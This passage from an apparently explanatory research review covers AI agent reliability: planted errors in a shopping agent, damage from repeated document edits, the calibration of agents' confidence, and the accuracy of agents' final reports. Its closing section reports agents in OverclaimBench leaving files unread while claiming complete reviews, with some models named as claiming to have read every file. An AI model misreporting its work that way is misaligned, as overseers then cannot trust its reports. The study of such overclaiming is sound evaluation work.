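More than half of the failed runs contained several types of wrong argument, which Xiong and colleagues interpret as one failure leading to another. But one missing detail could produce two wrong arguments without either causing the other. They also compared only the arguments with those of the original run, so they did not measure how many of the errors reached a final answer. The four models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones may guess less often.

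### Wrong values in a shopping agent

RITE, the benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues had agents take over recorded online-shopping runs, follows planted errors to the final answer. It uses nine workflows from a company's internal platform, for tasks such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. The researchers made each test case as follows:

1. They ran a workflow on logged data, with actions such as sending messages switched off, and recorded every step.
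2. They chose a value that one tool had produced, that a later step used, and that probably affected the outcome.
3. They replaced it with a plausible wrong value of the same format. In 147 cases they changed the output of the tool, and in 20 cases an argument of a later call.
4. They wrote a question whose answer depended on the value, and gave the agent up to 25 steps to answer it.

Every error was repairable because repeating the original call would return the correct value. The models solved 72% to 83% of the cases with correct values, but 28% to 40% with planted errors. They noticed the problem in only 21% to 34% of the runs with planted errors.

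In the table, "success kept" is the success rate with the error, divided by the success rate with the correct value. A model judged whether using the wrong value would change the agent's business result.

| Kind of error | Cases | Would change the result | Noticed | Success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 95% | 12% | 29% |
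| Number in a neighbouring range | 32 | 66% | 34% | 30% |
| Similar wording with another meaning | 40 | 93% | 23% | 38% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 35 | 94% | 27% | 56% |
| Similar but wrong item | 23 | 83% | 26% | 61% |

Wrong categories did the most damage, and agents rarely noticed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only to someone who considers the rest of the user's history. In one case, they changed the category of an article that a user had read from "Finance, Stocks" to "Pet, Cat", and asked GLM-5.2 whether to recommend finance or pet broadcasts. The request mentioned an interest in news about CATL, a battery maker, but GLM-5.2 took the article as strong evidence of an interest in pets. The error then affected how it read other, correct evidence. Summaries of the user's videos showed comedy and daily life but no finance, and it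 treated the absence of finance as confirmation. Its final answer recommended cat food and cat litter.

Of the 167 errors planted across the benchmark, 21 would have left the business result unchanged. In one case, the average watch time was 77 seconds in one version and 64 in the other, but both led to the same action because the workflow only checked whether the figure exceeded 60. The success rates barely reflect this, because the judge required support for every important claim in the answer. An agent that reported the wrong watch time could therefore fail even though its recommendation was right.

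The judge was generally stricter than human reviewers. Of 100 runs that both graded, the reviewers considered 89 solved and the judge only 69. The true success rates are therefore probably higher than the reported ones. The comparison between correct and wrong values is more reliable, since the same judge graded both.

The errors lasted mainly because agents rarely repeated the original call. They did so in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a planted error, and got the correct value in 87 of those runs. When agents noticed something wrong, they solved 66% of cases if they repeated the call and 39% if they did not.

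An agent can lose a value even after correcting it. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B was looking for the last viewer comment in the opening phase of a broadcast. It replaced a wrong time interval with the right one and fetched the right comments. Another tool then returned no information about the phases, so the agent made up a ten-minute opening phase and picked a comment from the wrong part of the broadcast.

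Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, but the early errors did more harm. Agents kept 40% of their normal success after an early error and 47% after a late one. The difference is small, and only 13 cases had late errors, but it is plausible that early errors do more harm because they have more steps left to affect.

### Damage from repeated edits

An error can also remain in a file after the conversation that produced it has ended. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original accounts, so the result can be checked against the original without an answer key for the steps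 in between.

They built 310 such cases from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits. For every field they wrote software that extracts the content and scores how much of it survived. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all.

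| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

GPT-5 would have ranked slightly above Kimi K2.5 in a short test, but it ended almost 16 points lower. A document typically came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, although the averages suggest a steady decline. These sudden losses account for about 80% of the total damage, so a user who checks only the first few edits may find nothing wrong.

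If every round trip had lowered the score by the same proportion as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended at about 56 (0.943 to the tenth power) instead of 71.5. The loss slowed further when the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits, although GPT-5.4 still fell below 60. Difficult documents and edits probably account for much of the early loss, as with tasks of unequal difficulty, and later edits cannot remove content that is already gone.

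Every edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier instructions or answers, and errors carried over only in the files. Self-conditioning through the conversation therefore cannot explain the damage. In some badly damaged documents, the content that a later instruction referred to no longer existed, so an earlier, unnoticed error made that edit impossible.

The type of file made a large difference. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly (scores of at least 98), but the best model reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on prose, earnings reports and music notation. They also had more trouble reorganising a whole document than making local changes. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice because nothing seems to be missing.

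Scores were also lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. In this test, tools for running code and editing files lowered the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 9 points, perhaps partly because the models often rewrote whole files instead of changing them with a program.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and its harness as much simpler than those of commercial products, which may check each edit. The caveat is fair, since few people repeatedly split and merge the same accounts without looking at them. The models are also no longer the newest, and scores had risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. But the results may also understate the damage, because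 in about one in six of the edits Laban and colleagues checked, the model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial change is easier to reverse.

### When one agent hands work to another

In the invoice example, an agent working alone still has the 25 invoices in its context when it writes the total, so it could notice that the number looks suspicious. If it instead passes only "$38,450" to a second agent that writes the monthly report, the second agent can discover the error only by fetching the invoices itself, and nothing in the message gives it a reason to do so.

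One advantage of a handoff is that the second agent does not read the first one's mistakes and so cannot imitate them. But in the editing experiment, damage still accumulated in the files even though each edit was made in a new session.

Correct information can also get lost between agents. *Harness as a Language* (2026) compared two ways of handing over a long series of tasks. In the first, each agent wrote out what the next one needed to know, but in nearly every run the agents eventually stopped maintaining this history, and a later task that depended on it failed. In the second, the harness stored everything that earlier agents had seen in a variable that the next agent could search. After 65 handoffs, an agent found the details it needed there and answered correctly. Because the history stays outside the prompt until the agent searches it, this method may also expose the agent to fewer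 old mistakes than a full transcript would.

Researchers have begun to inject faults into the messages between agents, because many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on these faults, and an earlier framework, MAS-FIRE, includes them among other kinds. The method comes from network engineering, where testers drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt messages on purpose. But a group of agents that copes with every lost or garbled message could still put the wrong total of $38,450 in the monthly report if that total arrived promptly and unaltered.

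## Whether an agent's confidence matches its success

The wrong total of $38,450 would do less harm if the agent had reported low confidence in it, because an accountant would then know to check it. Researchers usually measure confidence by asking the model for the percentage probability that a run will succeed or has succeeded. In most experiments with agents, the estimate is far too high, and it is often not much higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

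### Three scores for stated confidence

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. For each task i, it states a probability pᵢ of success, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with success in groups. The researcher sorts the tasks into bands of confidence, such as 70–79% and 80–89%, finds the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks n_b in each band b:

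ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in b − success rate in b|.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Zero is the best value for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

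AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ × P(p_success = p_failure).

A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking no better than a coin toss gives 0.5.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, succeeds at three, and says 80% every time. All ten tasks fall in one band, so the ECE is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 4.6 and a score of 0.46. Every success ties with every failure, so AUROC is 0.5. Two other agents with the same outcomes might state different numbers:

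| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the three successes, 80% on the seven failures | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1 |

An agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate successes from failures. The same is true of the monthly totals all marked 70%. The agent in the last row has the worst calibration error, but someone who checked every run marked below 90% would find all seven failures.

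An agent that always states its true success rate s as its confidence gets a Brier score of s(1 − s), which is 0.21 here. An agent with a higher score would have done better by stating its average success rate every time.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

The fullest study of agents' confidence so far comes from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, where the average change covers 107 lines in about four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run it, and it gave its estimates at different points:

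- Before the work, it saw the description of the problem and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch, meaning the set of changes to the code.
- In another version of the last test, its prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
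|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 30%. Every Brier score for the estimates in the table was also worse than the model would have got by giving its average success rate as the estimate for every run. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this constant estimate would have scored 0.23, while the actual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.40.

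These numbers are for a reviewer that had not worked on the patch. The agent that wrote it might have given a different estimate, since it had a record of which parts had caused trouble. A reviewer allowed to run the project's tests would presumably have given more accurate estimates.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success distinguished successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it, even though the later estimates drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, it gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing the patch, it found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

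The comparison is too imprecise to show whether the models' confidence predicts success better before the work than after it. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. For GPT, the intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70. AUROC was higher before the work in all three models, but these results are not independent because the models attempted the same 100 tasks, and the difference for Gemini was only 0.02.

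The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the mean estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended below its actual success rate. The averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the drop doesn't suggest that the agents were noticing trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38). GPT's last estimates had its lowest calibration error, 0.19, because they were lower and therefore closer to the truth on average, but their AUROC was 0.53, which means they barely helped to predict which runs would fail.

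Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the runs progressed. But the checkpoints are set at fractions of a run's total steps, and that total is known only after the run ends, so a live monitor could not use exactly the same method.

### Why asking for bugs helped

An agent asked to confirm that a patch works tends to list what looks right about it. In one example, a patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an additional identifier for books. It added the identifier to a list of default fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because it followed the pattern of the other fields. A reviewer prompted to find bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

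Looking for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. Some of the improvement may be trivial, because when most patches fail, any instruction that lowers a model's estimates of success will bring them closer to the truth, even if the model finds no bugs.

To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the estimates fell for failed and successful patches separately. The prompt lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed patches and 5 points on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. For these two models, the drops seem to reflect real problems, although neither difference is statistically clear. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones.

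For GPT, then, the same benefit was available without a second review. Platt scaling takes the stated confidence c and replaces it with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + b)),

where a and b are constants chosen to fit past outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates, this brought the calibration error down to 0.01. As long as a is positive, the rescaling keeps the order of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the rescaled numbers probably lie close to 35%, which is accurate about patches in general and not much help with any particular one. A team also needs a record of similar tasks with known results before it can rescale anything, whereas it can ask for bugs on the first day.

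Asking another company's model for a second opinion would have added little. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Newer models

The models in that study are about a year old. Most results from late 2026 still show overconfidence, but the gap between confidence and success is smaller in some tests, and in at least one case the model was underconfident.

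The widest recent gap between confidence and success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly worded, 87 remained. The model's mean forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

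| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The calibration error was 0.51 and the Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.71, which suggests the estimates were of some use for ranking problems. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated 75% or higher would have solved four of them, compared with five of the other 70. Part of the gap between confidence and success comes from the model choosing the problems by its own estimates, which selects many problems whose chances it had overrated. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them closely related.

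The gap is smaller on ordinary computer work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models only the description of a command-line task and asked them to estimate their chance of completing it. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two models with nine billion parameters each overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All three models gave lower forecasts on the harder benchmark, but their forecasts fell by less than their success rates.

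GLM-5.2's gap is smaller partly because it completed 73% of the easier tasks, which left less room for overestimation. Its Brier score of 0.21 is slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by predicting 73% every time. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their own work. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores in the mid-nineties to several of its programs whose true scores were below 50.

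Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. This may reflect better work more than better judgement. Its programs passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so an agent with the same results that rated itself 85 every time would also have underrated its work by more than 10 points on average. On the one program where Opus 5 did very badly, a version of the PHP language, it guessed around 70 and scored 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed around 70 on that program and scored 14.5%.

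Models differ in how much of the confidence scale they use. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions by searching for evidence, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90–100 for almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range. The audit also found that models gave an answer even when they did not know it.

Models seem to find it easier to judge their chance of success on a single question than on a whole run. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, was underconfident on every type of question. One tester is a weak basis for comparing models with people in general, but the result suggests that models can state sensible probabilities in some settings. A model answering a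 multiple-choice question can see all the options, while an agent may never see the truncated table or broken function that makes its run fail.

How well an agent's confidence matches its success also depends on what it can check. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents run specialist scientific software and predict how well their answers would score. The agents were overconfident on average. Their prediction error shrank sharply when they received a full recipe for the task, but hardly changed when they were instructed to verify their answers. Unsurprisingly, the error also shrank when agents could use a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution. A real system could offer only a weaker check, such as examples with known answers.

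### Other sources of confidence

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, researchers can estimate confidence from another signal, train the model to state it more accurately, or ask the model a more specific question. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates confidence from the probabilities of the words the agent wrote. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) estimates it from the model's internal activations. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewards the model for accurate estimates during training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates doubts about the action from doubts about the user's request.

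| Method and test | Models in the study | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the whole trace, compared with stated confidence, on science questions | From 20 billion parameters to large commercial models | 0.45 to 0.10 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Probe on activations, compared with trace features, on command-line tasks | 7 to 14 billion (result for 14 billion) | 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
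| Training on outcomes, compared with the untrained agent, on household tasks | 7 billion, with a smaller test on 14 billion (result for 7 billion) | 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 | 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 in the first three steps |
| Separate number for doubts about the request | 35 billion to large commercial models | Still 0.24 to 0.66 with GPT-5.1 | About the same |

The rows come from different tasks and different starting points, so they do not rank the methods.

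### Features of the whole trace

When a model writes a token, the software that runs it can record how probable the model considered that token. Zhang, Xiong and Wu collect these probabilities for the entire run and condense them into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, some how much it varies within a step, some the first and last steps, and some simply the length of the run. A logistic model then turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success:

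p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)).

The x's are the features, and the weights w and the constant b are estimated from past runs with known outcomes. The method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, needs only a few hundred such runs. In a comparison using 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input. A version that sets the weights of uninformative features to zero usually did best.

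The features improve the ranking of confidence scores on some tests and only their scale on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the average probability of the last step's tokens as the confidence score gave a calibration error of 0.42. Rescaling that score with a single constant lowered the error to 0.14, and the full method lowered it to 0.10, so rescaling alone could provide most of the improvement in calibration. The full method also raised AUROC, a measure of how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, from 0.61 to 0.71, which rescaling alone did not do.

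On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the pattern was reversed. Calibration error fell from 0.44 with rescaling to 0.03 with the full method, but AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. The Brier score of 0.09 is low, but an agent that is right 10% of the time would get the same score by always stating 10% confidence.

Most of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, and a model judged whether each answer was right, agreeing with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general version on several datasets together. It had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, whose questions were outside its training data. The main practical obstacle is that many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its token probabilities.

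### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that it passes to the next layer. A probe is a small statistical model used to predict something from these activations. Mammen and colleagues built two probes and tested them on 200 command-line tasks, about 1,000 database queries and about 1,000 short Python problems, each with an automatic check of the result.

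The first probe compares the activations at successive points in the run, such as the end of the reasoning and the end of the action, and summarises in 28 numbers how far and how steadily they shift. The second probe averages the last layer's activations at the end of every action in the run except the final submission, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. A logistic model then predicts success from these numbers, and Platt scaling adjusts the second probe's predictions.

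One of the two probes had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task, ahead of the trace features and a simple average of token probabilities. On database queries with the 14-billion-parameter model, the action probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the trace features.

The average token probability, after rescaling, had the lowest calibration error of any method, including the probes, in four of the nine combinations. In one of those four, DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, its error of 0.006 meant almost perfect calibration, but its AUROC of 0.48 was slightly worse than chance at picking out failures.

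Only companies that run a model themselves can use a probe, because it needs the model's weights. The experiment also has only one run per task, so a probe could score well by recognising hard tasks from their content, without detecting anything wrong in how the agent approached them.

### Training on actual outcomes

Hathidara's experiment can tell these two abilities apart, because the agent attempts each task several times. At every step the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, writes an action and a confidence that the whole run will succeed. Training then works as follows:

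1. The agent makes six attempts at the same task.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in it takes on that label.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for its confidence c, with small additions for the correct format and for varied answers.
4. The training adjusts the model towards steps that earned more than the average for that task, counting both the outcome and the confidence.

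The reward favours honest estimates. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states a confidence of c, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 20%, an agent that says 20% gets an average reward of 0.84, and one that says 80% gets 0.48.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, calibration error fell by at least 70% after training, while the agent's success rate stayed about the same, at roughly 20%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the average success rate across steps. Mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. That share is lower than 20% because failed runs go on longer. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

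The training improved the ranking early in the run. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, and training on the format alone produced no such gain. But the agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC did not clearly improve. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. In TextWorld, a set of text games, this within-task AUROC improved somewhat in the first three steps, but the gain faded over the rest of the run.

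An agent that can recognise hopeless tasks can pass them to a person at the start. But if it can't recognise a failing attempt, a user gains little by having it try a task three times and keep the attempt it rates most likely to have succeeded.

Run length can also distort these scores. A late step usually belongs to a run that has gone wrong, so on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had a higher AUROC (0.79 in ALFWorld and 0.86 in TextWorld) than the trained confidence (0.68 and 0.72). Hathidara's comparison of early steps avoids this distortion. With a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on a smaller test, so the benefit for larger models is uncertain.

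### Knowing when to ask the user

A single confidence score combines kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because forty shirts match the description or because the user never mentioned a size, and in the second case it should ask the user.

Matsnev's prompt has the agent state two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has exactly one interpretation, 0.5 if the user has left at least one preference open, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the usual estimate of how likely the next action is to help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

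To test it, Matsnev took tasks from WebShop and ALFWorld and removed details from half of them, such as a shirt's colour or the place where a mug belongs. When the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were necessary) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

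Splitting confidence into separate estimates raised F1 by 0.21 to 0.28 on average across five models, compared with two prompts that ask for a single estimate. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 asked questions about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were necessary.

The absolute scores are less impressive. Because half of the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The five models averaged 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.46 in WebShop. In WebShop, only GLM-4.7 scored above 0.67, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.15. F1 is a generous measure for an agent that always asks, since users would not tolerate one. Still, the models often missed that a shopping request lacked a colour, perhaps because "find me a shirt" is an ordinary request.

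The extra questions in the prompt lowered average task success from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the split. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned mostly about whether the request was complete and little about the task.

Splitting the number did not fix overconfidence about the outcome, as GPT-5.1's stated confidence remained above its success rate on all five benchmarks. Matsnev also found that a score combining the confidence of many steps can measure the length of the run instead. In ALFWorld, a score based on the product of the step confidences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.91, but replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96.

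### What a ranking is worth to a reviewer

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 runs and 300 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks the runs with the lowest confidence and recognises every error in them. If confidence among successes and among failures follows bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines how much the reviewer finds:

| AUROC | Errors found by checking 200 runs | Runs to check to find 270 of the 300 errors |
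|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 900 |
| 0.6 | 82 | 845 |
| 0.7 | 107 | 764 |
| 0.8 | 135 | 645 |
| 0.9 | 167 | 478 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 270 |

With an AUROC of 0.7, typical of the better results above, the reviewer finds almost twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size. This helps if some review is better than none, but it is a poor basis for letting the agent work alone, because catching 90% of the errors still requires checking three-quarters of the runs. At 0.55, the value for Claude's estimates of finished patches, the ranking is barely better than random sampling.

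Calibration doesn't affect the table, since the reviewer uses only the order of the runs. For example, the system in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) either makes a decision itself or passes it to someone else. Averaged over different thresholds, the error rate among the decisions it kept was 1.9%, compared with 14.5% when it passed on decisions at random, although its calibration error was 0.13. Calibration matters when someone has to decide how many runs to review, or whether a run marked 90% is safe to accept without review.

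Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured the workload with real agents. Sixteen agents each audited the same 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each stated a confidence with its answer. The rule was to accept the answer if the confidence reached a threshold and otherwise send the case to a clinician, so that

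overall accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × 0.9).

The clinician's accuracy of 0.9 is an assumption. The threshold was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half.

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the cases correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To guarantee 76% accuracy, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The guarantee required a safety margin, so the threshold had to produce 81% accuracy on the first half of the cases. By the formula, picking cases at random would have meant reviewing about 48% for either model. Using the model's confidence to pick them therefore reduced the share reviewed by roughly 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

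The choice of threshold also depends on how many different confidence values an agent uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five across all its cases, while GPT-5.4-mini used 36. If an agent gives 95% confidence for half of its answers, the clinic can review all of that half or none of it.

The reviewer's accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. No agent was right more than 90% of the time on the answers it was most confident in, so with a clinician who is right 90% of the time, no confidence threshold could raise the system's accuracy above 90%.

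## Whether agents report their own work accurately

Few agents state the probability that they succeeded unless asked. Users normally get a closing message about what the agent did and use it to decide whether to check the work. That message can be wrong about a task that succeeded or accurate about one that failed, so test results depend on whether researchers compare it with what the agent did or with the task's outcome.

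### Three ways to check a final report

A tester can compare the report with the trace, to see whether the agent did the work it describes, or with the end state, to see whether the task succeeded. The tester can also take each claim separately and look for the evidence behind it. Suppose the invoice agent, which should find 40 invoices worth $61,200, ends its run with one of these messages:

| Final message | What happened | Trace | End state | Evidence for each claim |
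|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked all 40 invoices for duplicates and saved the total, $61,200." | The agent never looked for duplicates | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| "I added up the 25 invoices the tool returned and saved the total, $38,450." | The tool left out 15 invoices | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| "I saved the total, $61,200. It rose because a supplier raised its prices." | The agent never looked at prices | Passes | Passes | Fails |

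The agent that saved $38,450 described its work accurately, but its total is wrong. Checking every claim takes the most effort, since claims about causes and claims about quantities need different evidence. It also catches everything that comparing the report with the trace would catch, because a report of work the agent never did is also an unsupported claim.

### Reviews with unread files

An agent overclaims when its final report claims work that its own trace shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures this with OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240), and a work plan drawn from a software team's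 backlog (519). Nothing is broken, and the files fit into each commercial model's context window. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers scored each run as follows:

1. They listed every line that occurs in only one of the files.
2. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result.
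3. If any file was untouched, a judge model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.
4. The judge also checked which of the one to four defects planted in each task the agent had reported.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
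| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the omission. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had opened only 175.

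Omissions can be harder to spot than false claims because every word may be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But an agent can compile a module without reading any of its text, and this one had read from only 136 of them.

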